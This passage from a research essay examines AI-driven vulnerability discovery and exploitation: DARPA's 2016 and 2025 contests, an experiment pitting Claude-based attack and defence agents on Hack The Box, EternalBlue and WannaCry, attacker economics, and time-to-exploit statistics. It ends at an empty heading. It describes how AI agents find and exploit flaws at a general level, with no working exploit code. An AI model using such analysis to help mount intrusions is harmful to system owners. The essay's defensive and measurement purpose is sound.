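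Shellphish's machine exploited the most sets of programs, 15, and had the fewest exploited by rivals, 12. It still finished behind Xandra, the runner-up, which was only fourth in attack. Xandra was first at preventing exploits and second at keeping its services running, according to its builders' paper, *Xandra*. Luck may have decided some of the lower places. In the first round of a program's life, before anyone could have patched it, all seven machines should have had the same availability. Their averages ranged from 0.982 to 0.999, and according to a calculation in Phrack's article, this could have changed the order of every machine except the winner.

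DARPA (2016) announced that Mayhem was the first machine DEF CON had invited to its capture-the-flag tournament for people. It finished last of 15. DARPA's programme manager, Michael Walker, was not surprised, and compared the contest to the first computer chess tournament in 1970. He was more impressed that one machine had found and proved a recreated version of an old flaw in the mail program Sendmail, which researchers had long studied as an example of what automatic tools could not find.

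As of January 2017, Shellphish was the only finalist to have published its entire system. However, the system handled programs for DECREE, which nobody used outside the contest. The team's release of angr, its general tool for symbolic execution, was probably more useful to defenders of ordinary software. DARPA returned to the idea seven years later with real software and language models, and Shellphish reached that final too.

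### A contest that paid for repairs

The AI Cyber Challenge ran from 2023 to 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, studied the organisers' records and the code of all seven finalists. The final in summer 2025 lasted about 143 hours. The finalists' systems had to examine 53 projects based on real open-source programs in C and Java, such as the download tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

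Nobody attacked anybody in this contest. The organisers tried to set the points for each kind of answer by how much of a developer's time it would save:

| What a system submitted | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that triggers a flaw | 1 to 2 |
| A patch that works | 3 to 6 |
| A verdict on a warning from another tool | 0.5 to 1 |
| A report that links these for one flaw | Up to 7, or as low as −7 if wrong |

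Faster answers earned more points, and a system lost points if too many of its answers were wrong. The emphasis on repair reflects complaints from software maintainers. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *OSS-CRS* that curl stopped paying for bug reports after AI-written submissions overwhelmed its reviewers, and that FFmpeg's maintainers criticised Google for reporting valid bugs without supplying patches.

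Atlantis, the winning system, earned 79.6 of its 392.8 points for finding flaws and 171 for repairing them. BugBuster, another finalist, earned 70.1 points for finding flaws but only 14.2 for repairs, because of a fault in the part that submitted patches, and it finished sixth. A machine could do well with few patches under the 2016 rules, but not under the 2025 rules. Neither ranking shows whether attackers or defenders gain more from automation.

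### How many flaws the systems found

DARPA first announced that the finalists had found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61%, and Axios reported those figures as shares of 70 flaws. DARPA has since corrected the figures, and its *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) now reports that the systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%).

Both percentages describe all seven finalists together, so a flaw counts as found if any one system found it. A defender who installed only one system should expect it to find and patch fewer. Atlantis, for example, did not work on any challenge based on the Java program POI, which contained seven of the planted flaws. DARPA's page also wrongly describes the 68% as a share of the flaws that the systems identified. The 43 patched flaws are 80% of the 54 identified and 68% of the 63 planted. The semifinal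 percentages in DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* are also shares of all the planted flaws. The systems found 22 of 59, or 37%, and patched 15, or 25%.

The 2025 finalists worked through 54 million lines of code and took only 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, but teams earned points for a patch without anyone having to install it. The 2016 contest added only a short delay, putting a patch into service two rounds after a machine submitted it, and a round could be as short as five minutes. Neither contest measured the kind of delay that left Pixel 2 owners exposed to Bad Binder.

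DARPA's announcement gives a cost of about $152 per competition task and compares it with bug bounties, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. It does not define a task, so the figure cannot be taken as the price of finding and fixing a flaw. Zhang and colleagues report that Atlantis used 87% of its computing budget and 59% of its language-model budget, about $103,000 in total. That is nearly $2,000 for each of the 53 projects, not counting its developers' two years of work, though it may still be cheap for what Atlantis found.

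### Planted flaws and real ones

The organisers made most of the 63 flaws by hand, modelling them on old ones, so that language models could not have seen them in training. They intended some to be easy to find because they wanted to test repair. In two-thirds of the scored projects, the systems received a recent change to the code and had to determine whether it had introduced a flaw. These changes were at most 1,407 lines long in projects with a planted flaw, and ranged from 3,200 to more than a million lines in projects without one.

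Zhang and colleagues tried standard tools on the same flaws to measure the difficulty. Ordinary fuzzing, aimed at the right part of each program for up to six hours, found 34 of the 63. It found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs often have to follow strict formats.

The finalists found 22 flaws that this fuzzing had missed, and Zhang and colleagues mainly credit language models. Some of these flaws lay behind compressed or encoded data, which random changes almost always ruin. A language model could read the code, work out the format and write a short program to produce a valid input. Of the 22 flaws, 15 came from recent changes to the code, which the models were especially good at judging. Most systems passed results both ways between the model and the fuzzer, so a model's failed attempt gave the fuzzer a better starting point.

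Repair had also become cheap. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, the inputs that triggered the flaws and asked it for patches. Using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, it correctly repaired 33 of the 63 flaws in at least one of three runs. The test cost about $120 in model fees, although people spent a week checking the patches.

The 86% score therefore depends partly on which flaws the organisers chose, and nobody can calculate an equivalent for natural flaws because their total number is unknown. The real flaws that the systems found by chance are better evidence that the systems work outside a contest. DARPA counted 18, with 11 patches, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with 12 patches. Every finalist found at least one. Some of the programs they searched had already been through years of fuzzing, so this is a good result for a few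 days' work.

Reliability mattered as much as skill. Atlantis scored nearly 80% more than Buttercup, the runner-up, mostly because it kept running. Buttercup stopped after the third of the final's seven phases, and RoboDuck, which came third, stopped after the fourth. Some systems also discarded correct answers. One planted flaw caused a crash only when the program received the same input twice, so a system that tried each input once did not detect it. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system using only standard techniques would have come in the top three if it had run reliably.

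### The released systems

All seven teams published their systems. DARPA offered another $1.4 million for teams that could show they had deployed their technology in critical infrastructure projects, according to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025).

More than half a year after the final, Chin and colleagues found the systems "largely unusable outside their original teams". The teams had built them for a cloud environment that the organisers shut down after the contest. Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 terabytes of storage. Four teams had added a simpler version or instructions for running their system locally, but combining one team's fuzzer with another team's patching tool was still hard. The cost could also deter volunteers, since a system without spending limits can run up more than $1,000 in language-model charges in an hour.

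Chin and colleagues built a framework to solve these problems. It runs such systems on an ordinary machine, limits their spending and accepts any program already set up for OSS-Fuzz. They moved Atlantis to the framework, tried it on eight OSS-Fuzz projects and found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them serious. The result is encouraging, but most of the researchers were at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, and they knew the system well.

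Attackers can download the same code. They would have the same difficulties running it, but they could ignore the patching half, which was harder to get right. They would mostly get inputs that crash a program, since the contest did not require full exploits.

### AI agents on both sides

The 2025 experiment in *Cybersecurity AI* applied the 2016 format to language models in 23 matches on the training site Hack The Box. In each 15-minute match, two teams received identical, vulnerable Linux machines. Each team had one agent to attack the other's machine and one to defend its own, all running on Claude Sonnet 4. The defender had the administrator's password, while the attacker had only the address of its target.

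| Result | Teams (of 46) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker got into the rival's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender patched a flaw and all services stayed up | 11 | 23.9% |
| The same, and no intruder got in | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders seem to have a clear lead in the first two rows, and chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap. The lead disappears when services have to stay up, with 11 successful defences against 13 break-ins. But 46 results are too few to show that the two sides are equal, since they are consistent with anything from a 14-point lead for defenders to a 22-point lead for attackers.

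The strict measures also penalise defenders, because they count a defence as failed if the agent patched nothing, even when nobody broke in. In the paper's match-by-match results, 18 of the 46 machines kept all their services up and had no intruder, although the defender had patched nothing on 11 of those. In total, attackers failed to get into 33 of the 46. Judged by the result that would matter most to a machine's owner, the defenders did rather better than the paper's headline comparison suggests, though often because the attacker was weak.

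Availability was the bigger problem. Of the 21 machines that lost points for availability, 15 had not been broken into, so break-ins cannot explain most of the disruption. According to the paper, defending agents often changed settings unrelated to any flaw, such as those for remote login. The same mistake hurt Shellphish badly in 2016, and an administrator would have good reason to fear it from an automatic patching tool.

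People sometimes had to redirect the agents, so the matches were not fully automatic. The researchers urge defenders to adopt the agent software, and some of them work for Alias Robotics, which makes it. The time limit probably hindered the attackers, since only one team gained full control of its rival's machine and a real intruder can take days. The defenders also had an unrealistic advantage, because they had the administrator's password and could install a patch as soon as they had written it.

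## What attackers did with ready-made exploits

The exploit generators described so far worked on small or artificial programs, so they are weak evidence of what happens when exploits become easy to get. Published exploits are better evidence, because other people can use them without having to write them, whether the author was a hobbyist, an intelligence agency or a machine. Attackers have had a growing supply of published exploits since the 1990s. They seem to have ignored most of them, but they did enormous damage with a few.

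### Three flaws from the 1990s

*Windows of Vulnerability*, which traced the phf flaw, also examined what sets off a wave of break-ins. Security specialists had argued for years, with almost no data, about whether publishing the details of a flaw helped intruders more than administrators. Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh took CERT/CC's records for 1996 to 1999 and chose the three cases with the most incidents. They read each incident's summary and counted the incident only if an intruder had clearly got in by using the flaw.

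| Program | Flaw made public | First known attack script | How long break-ins continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| phf, a web directory tool | February 1996 | June 1996 | Until November 1998 |
| IMAP, a mail server (two flaws) | March 1997 and July 1998 | May 1997 and July 1998 | A year or more |
| BIND, which translates internet names into addresses | April 1998 | About two months later | About six months |

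In each case a fix was available at least a month before victims reported break-ins, and most of the phf break-ins came after the script. Arbaugh and colleagues concluded that automating an attack causes widespread intrusions, while disclosing the flaw has at most an indirect effect. They thought prompt patching would have prevented almost all the reported intrusions.

The conclusion about automation is plausible, but three cases can't establish it. The researchers chose the flaws with the most incidents, so they had no examples of a script that hardly anybody used. Phf is also an odd example, because exploiting it took a single web request, which needed little skill even without a script. The script probably saved time instead. Search engines could list servers that ran phf, and some intruders looking for the IMAP flaws scanned millions of addresses. A script let an attacker try every address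 on a list with almost no manual work.

A companion study looked at how quickly the reports accumulated. Browne, Arbaugh and colleagues (2000), in *A Trend Analysis of Exploitations*, found that one formula fitted all three cases:

C = I + S × √M

Here C is the number of incidents reported so far, M is the time since exploitation began, and I and S are constants fitted to each case. If I is close to zero, the total doubles each time M quadruples. A flaw with 100 incidents after one month would have 200 after four months and 300 after nine. An administrator who patches in the fourth month is therefore too late for the worst period but still avoids many later attacks. Some of the slowdown may not be real, since Arbaugh and colleagues suspected that people stop reporting attacks on a flaw once it is no longer new.

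### Metasploit

In 2003 the security researcher H. D. Moore released Metasploit, a free collection of exploits in a common format. Before that, people who wanted to use a published exploit had to find it, check that it wasn't a trap, and often rewrite part of it. Metasploit gave them tested code and a single way to run it.

It also separated the exploit, which takes control of a program, from the payload, the code that runs afterwards. A 2004 version had 19 exploits and 27 payloads. If every payload had worked with every exploit, they would have made 513 different attacks. Many combinations didn't work, but someone writing a new exploit no longer had to write all the code that ran after it.

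Metasploit made exploits easier to use, and critics feared it would arm amateurs who could not have written their own. It also became a standard tool for penetration testers and for administrators checking their own systems. The security company Rapid7 bought the project in 2009 and kept the main version free.

It is hard to measure how many extra attacks Metasploit caused. Its contributors and attackers both prefer flaws that are serious, common and reliable to exploit. Even if attackers used the flaws that Metasploit has exploits for far more often than others, this would not show that Metasploit was the reason. A fair test would have to choose at random which of several similar flaws to add exploits for, and nobody has an incentive to do that.

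Better information exists about how soon free exploits appear. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied the Exploit Database, a separate public archive. Of the 11,079 exploits it could match to CVE entries, 14% came out before the patch and half came out within a month after it. The average delay was 37 days. Many later administrators therefore had much less time than those running phf, who had four months before the first known script.

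### EternalBlue

The most damaging free exploit was EternalBlue, which the US National Security Agency had developed for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. It worked without the victim opening a file or clicking a link, which made it ideal for a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue in April 2017.

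| Date in 2017 | Event | Days after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases a patch for supported versions of Windows | 0 |
| 17 March | NHS Digital, which runs national IT for England's health service, tells hospitals to install it | 3 |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 |
| 28 April | NHS Digital sends a second alert | 45 |
| 12 May | The WannaCry worm spreads around the world | 59 |
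| 27 June | The NotPetya worm spreads from Ukraine | 105 |

The WannaCry ransomware affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report on the attack's effects on English hospitals by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. The attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services. Of these, 34 were infected and locked out of some devices. The other 46 were not officially infected, but many shut down email and other systems as a precaution or lost access to records they shared with an infected trust. WannaCry also infected 595 GP practices.

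Five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. The NHS identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at about 19,500. At least 139 patients with suspected cancer had urgent referrals cancelled. No NHS organisation reported harm to patients or paid the ransom. The NHS had not calculated the cost of the disruption when the National Audit Office published its report.

Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, for which the patch had been available for 59 days. The National Audit Office found that the Department of Health had no formal way to check whether trusts had followed the two alerts. NHS Digital had inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack, and all of them had failed. Two days after the attack began, only 44% of GP practices had installed the necessary patches.

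Late patching does not explain every infection. About 5% of NHS machines, including some built into MRI scanners, still used Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting. Microsoft issued a public patch for XP only after the attack. Trusts often could not update medical equipment themselves, but they could have disconnected those machines from the rest of the network. The National Audit Office also reported that properly managed firewalls would have protected trusts whether or not they had patched.

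The damage would have been greater without some luck. On the first evening a security researcher activated a "kill switch" in WannaCry that stopped it from locking more machines. Of the 34 trusts that lost access to devices, 29 were in two regions that the worm reached early in the day.

NotPetya struck 46 days later, by which time anyone responsible for Windows computers had reason to know about the patch. It first got into companies through a tampered update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It then spread within their networks using passwords taken from infected machines and two leaked NSA exploits, one of which was EternalBlue. The passwords let it reach patched computers, so one unpatched machine could endanger a whole company. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand but gave victims no working way to recover their files. The US and British governments blamed the Russian military, and the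 White House put the damage at about $10 billion.

WannaCry is better evidence than NotPetya that a free exploit can cause attacks that would not otherwise have happened. No mass attack on the flaw is known from the 31 days between the patch and the leak, although attackers could already study the patch. WannaCry appeared 28 days after the leak. Errata Security had predicted in 2008 that somebody would have a working exploit within a day of the patch for a major flaw. Either this flaw was harder to exploit, or those who exploited it did not build a worm. NotPetya's makers probably had the resources to write their own exploit, and much of the malware's spread relied on stolen passwords.

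### Why attackers ignored most flaws

EternalBlue was exceptional. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) cites earlier research in which mass attacks on the web used only about 100 of the 50,000 flaws in public databases, or 0.2%. The count leaves out undetected attacks, and spies who choose their victims individually may use quite different flaws. But even if the count missed nine out of ten exploited flaws, attackers would have used only 2% of the flaws in the databases.

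Allodi and colleagues explain this by supposing that attackers avoid unnecessary work. Writing a new exploit costs a lot at the start, while continuing to use an old one costs very little. An old exploit loses value only as people install the patch. The model assumes that they do so at a constant rate, so the number of machines still exposed after time t is

N × θ × e^(−λt)

where N is the number of machines, θ is the share that had the flaw at the start, and λ is the rate of patching.

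Suppose an old exploit still works on 600,000 machines, and each one earns the attacker $1. A new exploit would work on those machines and 100,000 others, but cost $200,000 to write. It would earn only $100,000 more, so the attacker waits. Once patches have reduced the old exploit's reach to 300,000 machines, a new one that works on 700,000 would earn $400,000 more and is worth writing. A second exploit for the same version of a program usually earns nothing extra, because it works on the same machines as the first.

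The researchers tested this on records from the antivirus company Symantec, which cover more than a million computers for up to three years. For pairs of attacks on the same or similar machines, they checked whether the second attack used the same flaw as the first. In every category of software, it most often did. The second attack was more likely to use a new flaw than the old one only when the attacks were more than about 800 days apart. Among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploit. *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), an earlier version of the study, similarly found that an exploit lasted about two years before another replaced it.

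One exception supports the theory. Attackers used two flaws in the same version of Internet Explorer, which should be rare under the model. But the two exploits were nearly identical, and one could be made by rearranging the code of the other. The second exploit therefore took almost no work to make, and attackers used it even though it gave them access to few additional machines. This is only one pair, but examples of how mass attackers behaved in this situation are rare.

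The long life of old exploits is harder to reconcile with the model's assumption about patching. If 90% of machines had the patch after six months and the rest were patched at the same rate, only one in 10,000 would still be exposed after two years, which would hardly be worth an attacker's time. Old exploits probably stay useful because the last machines are patched much more slowly than the first, as happened with phf. Some of the attacks may also have come from old worms, which keep trying to spread long after their creators have lost interest and so don't reflect anyone's current choices.

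Allodi and colleagues mention two other explanations for the limited number of exploits in use. Perhaps only a few people can write reliable exploits, and they are too busy to write more. The researchers doubt this because criminals buy and rent exploits in competitive markets. Alternatively, attackers may struggle to find suppliers for the other parts of an attack. The Symantec records can't rule out either explanation because they show attacks on users, not the people who prepared them.

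### Was exploit writing the bottleneck?

Cheaper exploits should lead to many more attacks if a shortage of exploits was holding attackers back. Adkins and colleagues take roughly this view when they say that AI could turn rare expertise into something average criminals can buy. But if attackers already had more exploits than they could use, cheaper exploits alone would change much less, because attackers would still be limited by how well they could choose victims, get through their networks and make money.

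In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, Chauvin makes the most direct case that attackers are short of labour. He compares the roughly 240 flaws that CISA added to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue in 2025 with about 4,000 that received a critical rating that year. He attributes the 17-fold difference mostly to attackers not having enough time, and expects it to disappear once AI can write the exploits.

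That prediction assumes that attackers would want to use nearly all the critical flaws. If Allodi and colleagues are right, many are redundant, because a criminal who can already get into a program has little use for another way into the same machines. Attackers would still use more flaws if exploits were easier to make, as the Internet Explorer pair suggests. But they can exploit another flaw without reaching any new victims, so the factor of 17 could shrink a lot while the harm grew much less.

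RAND's median of 22 days, the main figure on how long exploits took to write, can support the view that writing them was quick or that it was a bottleneck. It comes from 207 exploits from one private research group, which RAND treated as a stand-in for a government's hackers. The group wrote more than 70% of them within a month. RAND called these times relatively short, while *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites about three weeks of skilled work per exploit as evidence of a bottleneck. It adds that exploit developers stay at the top of their field for only about three years on average.

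For mass attacks, RAND's reading seems more accurate. At the median of 22 days each, exploits for all 100 flaws in the web-attack count would take one expert about six years, so a small team could write them in one or two. This estimate is rough, because the median doesn't show how long the hardest exploits take and RAND warned against applying its results to different groups. Still, a criminal market with many buyers and sellers could presumably have paid for much more of this work if the exploits had been worth using.

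The public archives are further evidence that a shortage of exploits is not the main limit on ordinary mass attacks. Unit 42 matched more than 11,000 free exploits to known flaws, over a hundred times the number of flaws in the web-attack count. The gap is large enough that the conclusion holds even though some of those exploits target the same flaw, many only demonstrate a problem and would need more work, and the two counts cover different periods.

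Even WannaCry's operators struggled to make money. They had an exceptionally powerful exploit for free, but collected only about $140,000 in ransom, or around 70 cents per infected computer. The kill switch and their clumsy payment system reduced the takings, and a better exploit would not have fixed either problem.

Exploits as good as EternalBlue, however, are scarce and expensive. There was no known mass attack in the month before the leak, which suggests that criminals could not easily make such an exploit themselves. A tool that produced them on demand would give criminals something they had rarely had. The exploit-value formula also predicts that automation would lead to more attacks on small and obscure targets, for which an exploit could otherwise cost more than the attacker stood to gain.

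Which of the two explanations is right may matter less for language-model agents than it did for earlier tools. Chauvin separates writing an exploit from the intrusion that follows, in which attackers have to find their way around each victim's network. Like Murphy and Stone, he thinks a shortage of people to do this work has protected poorly defended organisations. Metasploit could not do it for its users, and WannaCry could only treat every victim alike, but an agent can adapt to each network and look for what is valuable there. Chauvin expects defenders eventually to find so many flaws that AI-written exploits run out of targets, but he thinks AI-run intrusions could remain a serious problem for much longer.

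## The time from public disclosure to attack

If exploits are getting easier to write, attackers should be striking sooner after a flaw becomes public. In the best-known figures, the average time to exploit did fall, from 63 days in 2018–19 to below zero by 2024. But most of the fall came before language models could write useful exploits, and part of it may come from how people collect the data.

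People first worried about this interval because of worms, whose arrival is easy to date. Slammer, Blaster and Witty appeared within 14 months of each other.

| Worm | Flaw or patch made public | Worm appeared | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | July 2002 | January 2003 | 185 |
| Blaster | July 2003 | August 2003 | 26 |
| Witty | March 2004 | March 2004 | 1 |
| Conficker | October 2008 | November 2008 | 29 |
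| WannaCry | March 2017 | May 2017 | 59 |

The next two famous worms each took longer than Witty to appear after disclosure, and WannaCry took longer than Blaster. In 2004 it would have been reasonable to expect future worms on the day of disclosure. But a few famous cases are weak evidence of a trend, and worms are a small and unusual part of all attacks.

### Attacks nobody had noticed

Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş, then at Symantec, used a more systematic method in *Before We Knew It* (2012). They had records of the files that appeared on 11 million computers, including files that antivirus companies identified as malicious only later. For each known flaw, they looked for the first file that exploited it. If that file appeared before the flaw was disclosed, attackers had used the flaw as a zero-day.

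The study behind the 240-day median that *A Survey on Security Metrics* cites found 18 flaws that were attacked before public disclosure. Nobody had previously known that 11 of them had been zero-days. The mean was 312 days. Negative times to exploit were therefore common enough to study long before anyone reported a negative average.

Bilge and Dumitraş also found that the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000 after disclosure, so a zero-day may do most of its harm after it is disclosed. Time to exploit measures only when the first attack happened. It doesn't distinguish a flaw that one spy agency used on three people from one that criminals used on three million.

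### Mandiant's average

The series that people quote most often comes from Mandiant, a company owned by Google that investigates break-ins.

| Period | Average time to exploit, in days |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 63 |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 |
| 2021–2022 | 32 |
| 2023 | 5 |
| 2024 | −1 |
| 2025 (estimate) | −7 |

The first two figures appear in SoS-VO's *Time-To-Exploit*, the next two in Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*, and the last two in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The periods overlap slightly and vary in length.

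Mandiant counts from the release of a patch to the first known attack, and includes only flaws that it knows attackers have used. Its 2023 sample had 138 flaws, of which attackers used 97 as zero-days and 41 only after a patch was out (matthewnichols, 2024, *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends*, a post on Google's security forum). Many of the dates are approximate because victims and investigators often don't publish the date of the first attack, or give only the month or quarter (CPO Magazine, *Mandiant*).

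The steep drop from 32 days to 5 might be due to a change in how Mandiant treated zero-days. It may have left them out at first and added them later. The 2023 average must include them. StackHawk (2026) repeats Google's finding that attackers exploited 12% of already-patched flaws within a day of the patch, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. These percentages match 5, 12 and 23 flaws out of 41, so they almost certainly describe the 2023 N-days. If 44% of the N-days took more than a month to be exploited, the N-days as a group must have averaged at least 15 days, and only zero-days could have brought the overall average down to five.

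It is less certain whether the earlier averages included zero-days. SoS-VO describes the 2021–22 figure as covering exploitation before or after disclosure, which suggests that they did, and neither Help Net Security article mentions a change of method. The numbers are also consistent with an unchanged method. Zero-days made up about 62% of the sample in 2021–22 and 70% in 2023. If each zero-day counts as zero days, the N-days must have averaged about 84 days in 2021–22 and 17 days in 2023. The larger share of zero-days alone would have lowered the overall average only from 32 days to 25, so the rest of the drop would have to come from shorter delays among N-days.

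Some of that shortening could be an effect of timing. Google posted the 2023 results in October 2024, when flaws from the previous December had been public for only ten months. The earlier sample covered two years, so its older flaws had much more time to be attacked. Later attacks on 2023 flaws would raise the average, but there may be few of them, because Mandiant found that attackers had used nearly all the N-days within six months.

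### What a negative average means

The average delay can be −7 days even when most attacks come after the patch. Suppose five flaws have delays of −60, −5, 1, 3 and 20 days. The mean is −8.2 days, although three of the five attacks came after the patch. The median is 1 day. A single long-running spy campaign can move the mean by weeks without changing the median.

Long delays can raise the mean well above the median. Tenable, a security company, measured the time from a flaw's entry in the CVE catalogue to the release of a working exploit in one of the main exploit collections. The mean was about 21 days, and the median was three days.

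Recent years also look faster than they are because slow attacks on flaws disclosed in those years haven't happened yet. If attackers use a sixth flaw 300 days after disclosure, the mean in the example rises from −8.2 to 43, while the median rises only from 1 to 2. StackHawk acknowledges that a partial year biases the result downwards, but claims that this can only move it towards zero, not below it. This holds for each flaw's delay, but the average can become negative when slow attacks are missing, as it does in the example.

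The opposite bias affects old flaws. Zero Day Clock, a public dashboard, combines six sources of data on exploits. According to Resilient Cyber, it showed a median delay of 771 days for 2018 and 84 days for 2021. Jericho (2026) objects in *Zero Day Clock* that hardly anyone was cataloguing exploited flaws in 2018. CISA's catalogue began only in November 2021. If attackers exploited a flaw as soon as it was disclosed in July 2018, but the first dated record of the exploitation came from that catalogue's launch, the delay would appear to be more than three years.

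Old flaws therefore tend to show longer delays between disclosure and attack than new ones, so the charted delay could fall even if attackers hadn't changed. Tom's Hardware described another of the dashboard's charts, in which no 2026 flaw remained unexploited after six weeks, compared with about 24% of 2025 flaws. That chart includes only flaws with a known exploit, and few 2026 flaws could have had a long delay because the year had barely started.

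Late discovery of attacks affects the figures in a less predictable way. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes spies who used malware called BRICKSTORM to stay on network devices for almost 400 days, while victims typically kept their logs for only 90 days. Investigators may therefore never learn when the break-in happened, and the true delay could be far more negative than the recorded one. As investigators get better at tracing attacks back to their start, the average will fall even if attackers behave as before.

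### A shorter median with fewer zero-days

*VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports two trends that appear to conflict. The share of known exploited vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation on or before the day of publication fell from 28.93% in 2025 to 23.43% in the first half of 2026, which seems to favour defenders. But the median time from CVE publication to known exploitation also fell, from 120 days to 80, which seems to favour attackers.

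The detailed counts in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) show how both can be true. They cover 884 KEVs for 2025 and 495 for the first half of 2026.

| First evidence of exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 29.0% | 23.4% |
| 1 to 31 days after | 9.0% | 15.2% |
| 32 to 365 days after | 25.8% | 31.5% |
| 1 to 2 years after | 10.4% | 11.3% |
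| 2 to 4 years after | 13.2% | 7.5% |
| More than 4 years after | 12.6% | 11.1% |

The first two rows add up to 38.0% for 2025 and 38.6% for 2026, so the share of flaws exploited within a month of publication hardly changed. The median fell by 40 days mainly because fewer of the newly exploited flaws were more than two years old (18.6%, down from 25.8%) and more were between one month and one year old.

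The growing number of disclosed flaws may have contributed. New CVEs rose 45% on the previous half-year, so recent flaws made up a larger share of those attackers could exploit. Suppose attackers exploit 1% of flaws within six months of disclosure and another 1% in the following six months. If each half-year brings 20,000 new flaws, attackers exploit 200 recent flaws and 200 older ones. If the next half-year brings 30,000, they exploit 300 recent flaws and 200 older ones. The median age of exploited flaws falls, even though the chance of a flaw being exploited at any given age hasn't changed.

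Garrity also grouped the flaws by when they were published, which avoids some of these problems. About 200 CVEs from the first half of 2026 were known to have been exploited within 31 days, compared with 196 and 194 in his half-year figures for 2024 and 2025. The number of newly exploited flaws of any age rose by only 10% from the previous half-year. So far, the 31-day count hasn't risen along with the number of flaws, as it should have if AI had made it much easier to turn new flaws into attacks. However, Garrity warns that evidence of exploitation often appears late.

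Two features of the catalogue complicate comparisons with earlier years. A third of the KEVs added in early 2026 were in content management systems, the software that runs many websites, and most of those were in WordPress plugins. Garrity attributes much of the growth since 2024 to security companies that began issuing many CVE entries for such plugins. VulnCheck also issues CVE entries, and published 34 of the 495. When a company issues an entry because it has already seen an attack, the time to exploit is zero or negative by definition.

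Other companies get very different numbers for the same period. Penligent points out that the security company Rapid7 reported that the median time before a flaw entered CISA's catalogue fell from 8.5 days to 5 in 2025. Rapid7 looked only at new flaws with high or critical severity, while VulnCheck included old and obscure ones. An administrator deciding how fast to patch a critical new flaw should give more weight to the five days than to the 80.

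### Zero-days and N-days in Google's counts

The number of zero-days has not changed in step with the time to exploit. Mandiant's average time to exploit fell from 5 days in 2023 to −7 in 2025, while Google counted 100 zero-days used by attackers in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (Stone and Sadowski, 2024) had earlier reported 106 for 2021 and initially 97 for 2023, over 50% more than in 2022. Charrier and colleagues see the totals as stabilising between 60 and 100 a year.

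The targets did change, with business software and equipment accounting for 48% of the zero-days in 2025, the highest share so far, while web browsers fell below 10%. Charrier and colleagues think browsers have become harder to attack, but add that attackers may also have become better at hiding. Many of the business products are firewalls and other devices at the edge of a network, which often can't run the software that detects intruders. Attacks on them can go on for a long time before anybody reports the flaw, which makes the time from disclosure to attack more negative.

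In September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group published newer figures in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*. Attackers had exploited 141 of the flaws disclosed from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly averages in Mascellino's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) allow an estimate of the number of N-days by subtraction.

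| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| N-days (the difference) | 2.5 | 7 |

Exploitation of N-days nearly tripled, while exploitation of zero-days rose by less than half, partly because of a jump to 22 in August. Recent flaws have had less time to attract attacks, so the figures understate the increase. Google's researchers say attackers may find it easier to use AI to analyse patches and published details than to find new flaws. Brumley and colleagues tried to automate that analysis in 2008.

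High-risk flaws account for much of the increase. Google gave that rating to 28 of the flaws exploited in 2025 and 75 of those exploited in the first eight months of 2026 (Markovic, 2026, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*). A Google analyst told Greig (2026, *Google*) that such flaws are usually reliable to exploit and suitable for large-scale attacks.

One of Google's examples was a flaw that an AI research agent had found in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group exploited it within four days of disclosure, and five more did so within seven. This shows how quickly attackers can exploit a disclosed flaw, but it doesn't show that they used AI. Google calls confirmed exploitation of AI-found flaws an early indicator rather than an established trend.

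Google's increase is much larger than VulnCheck's, probably because the two companies count different things. VulnCheck counted 884 newly exploited flaws for 2025, and Google counted 127. VulnCheck's catalogue includes many flaws in WordPress plugins, so a large rise in attacks on serious business software would barely change its total. In both datasets, however, zero-days or their nearest equivalent made up a smaller share of exploited flaws in 2026 than in 2025.

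Mandiant's average could therefore rise in 2026 even if attackers are getting faster. Every N-day adds a positive number to the calculation, so a surge of attacks a few days after the patch would move the average from −7 days towards zero.

### How long users take to install patches

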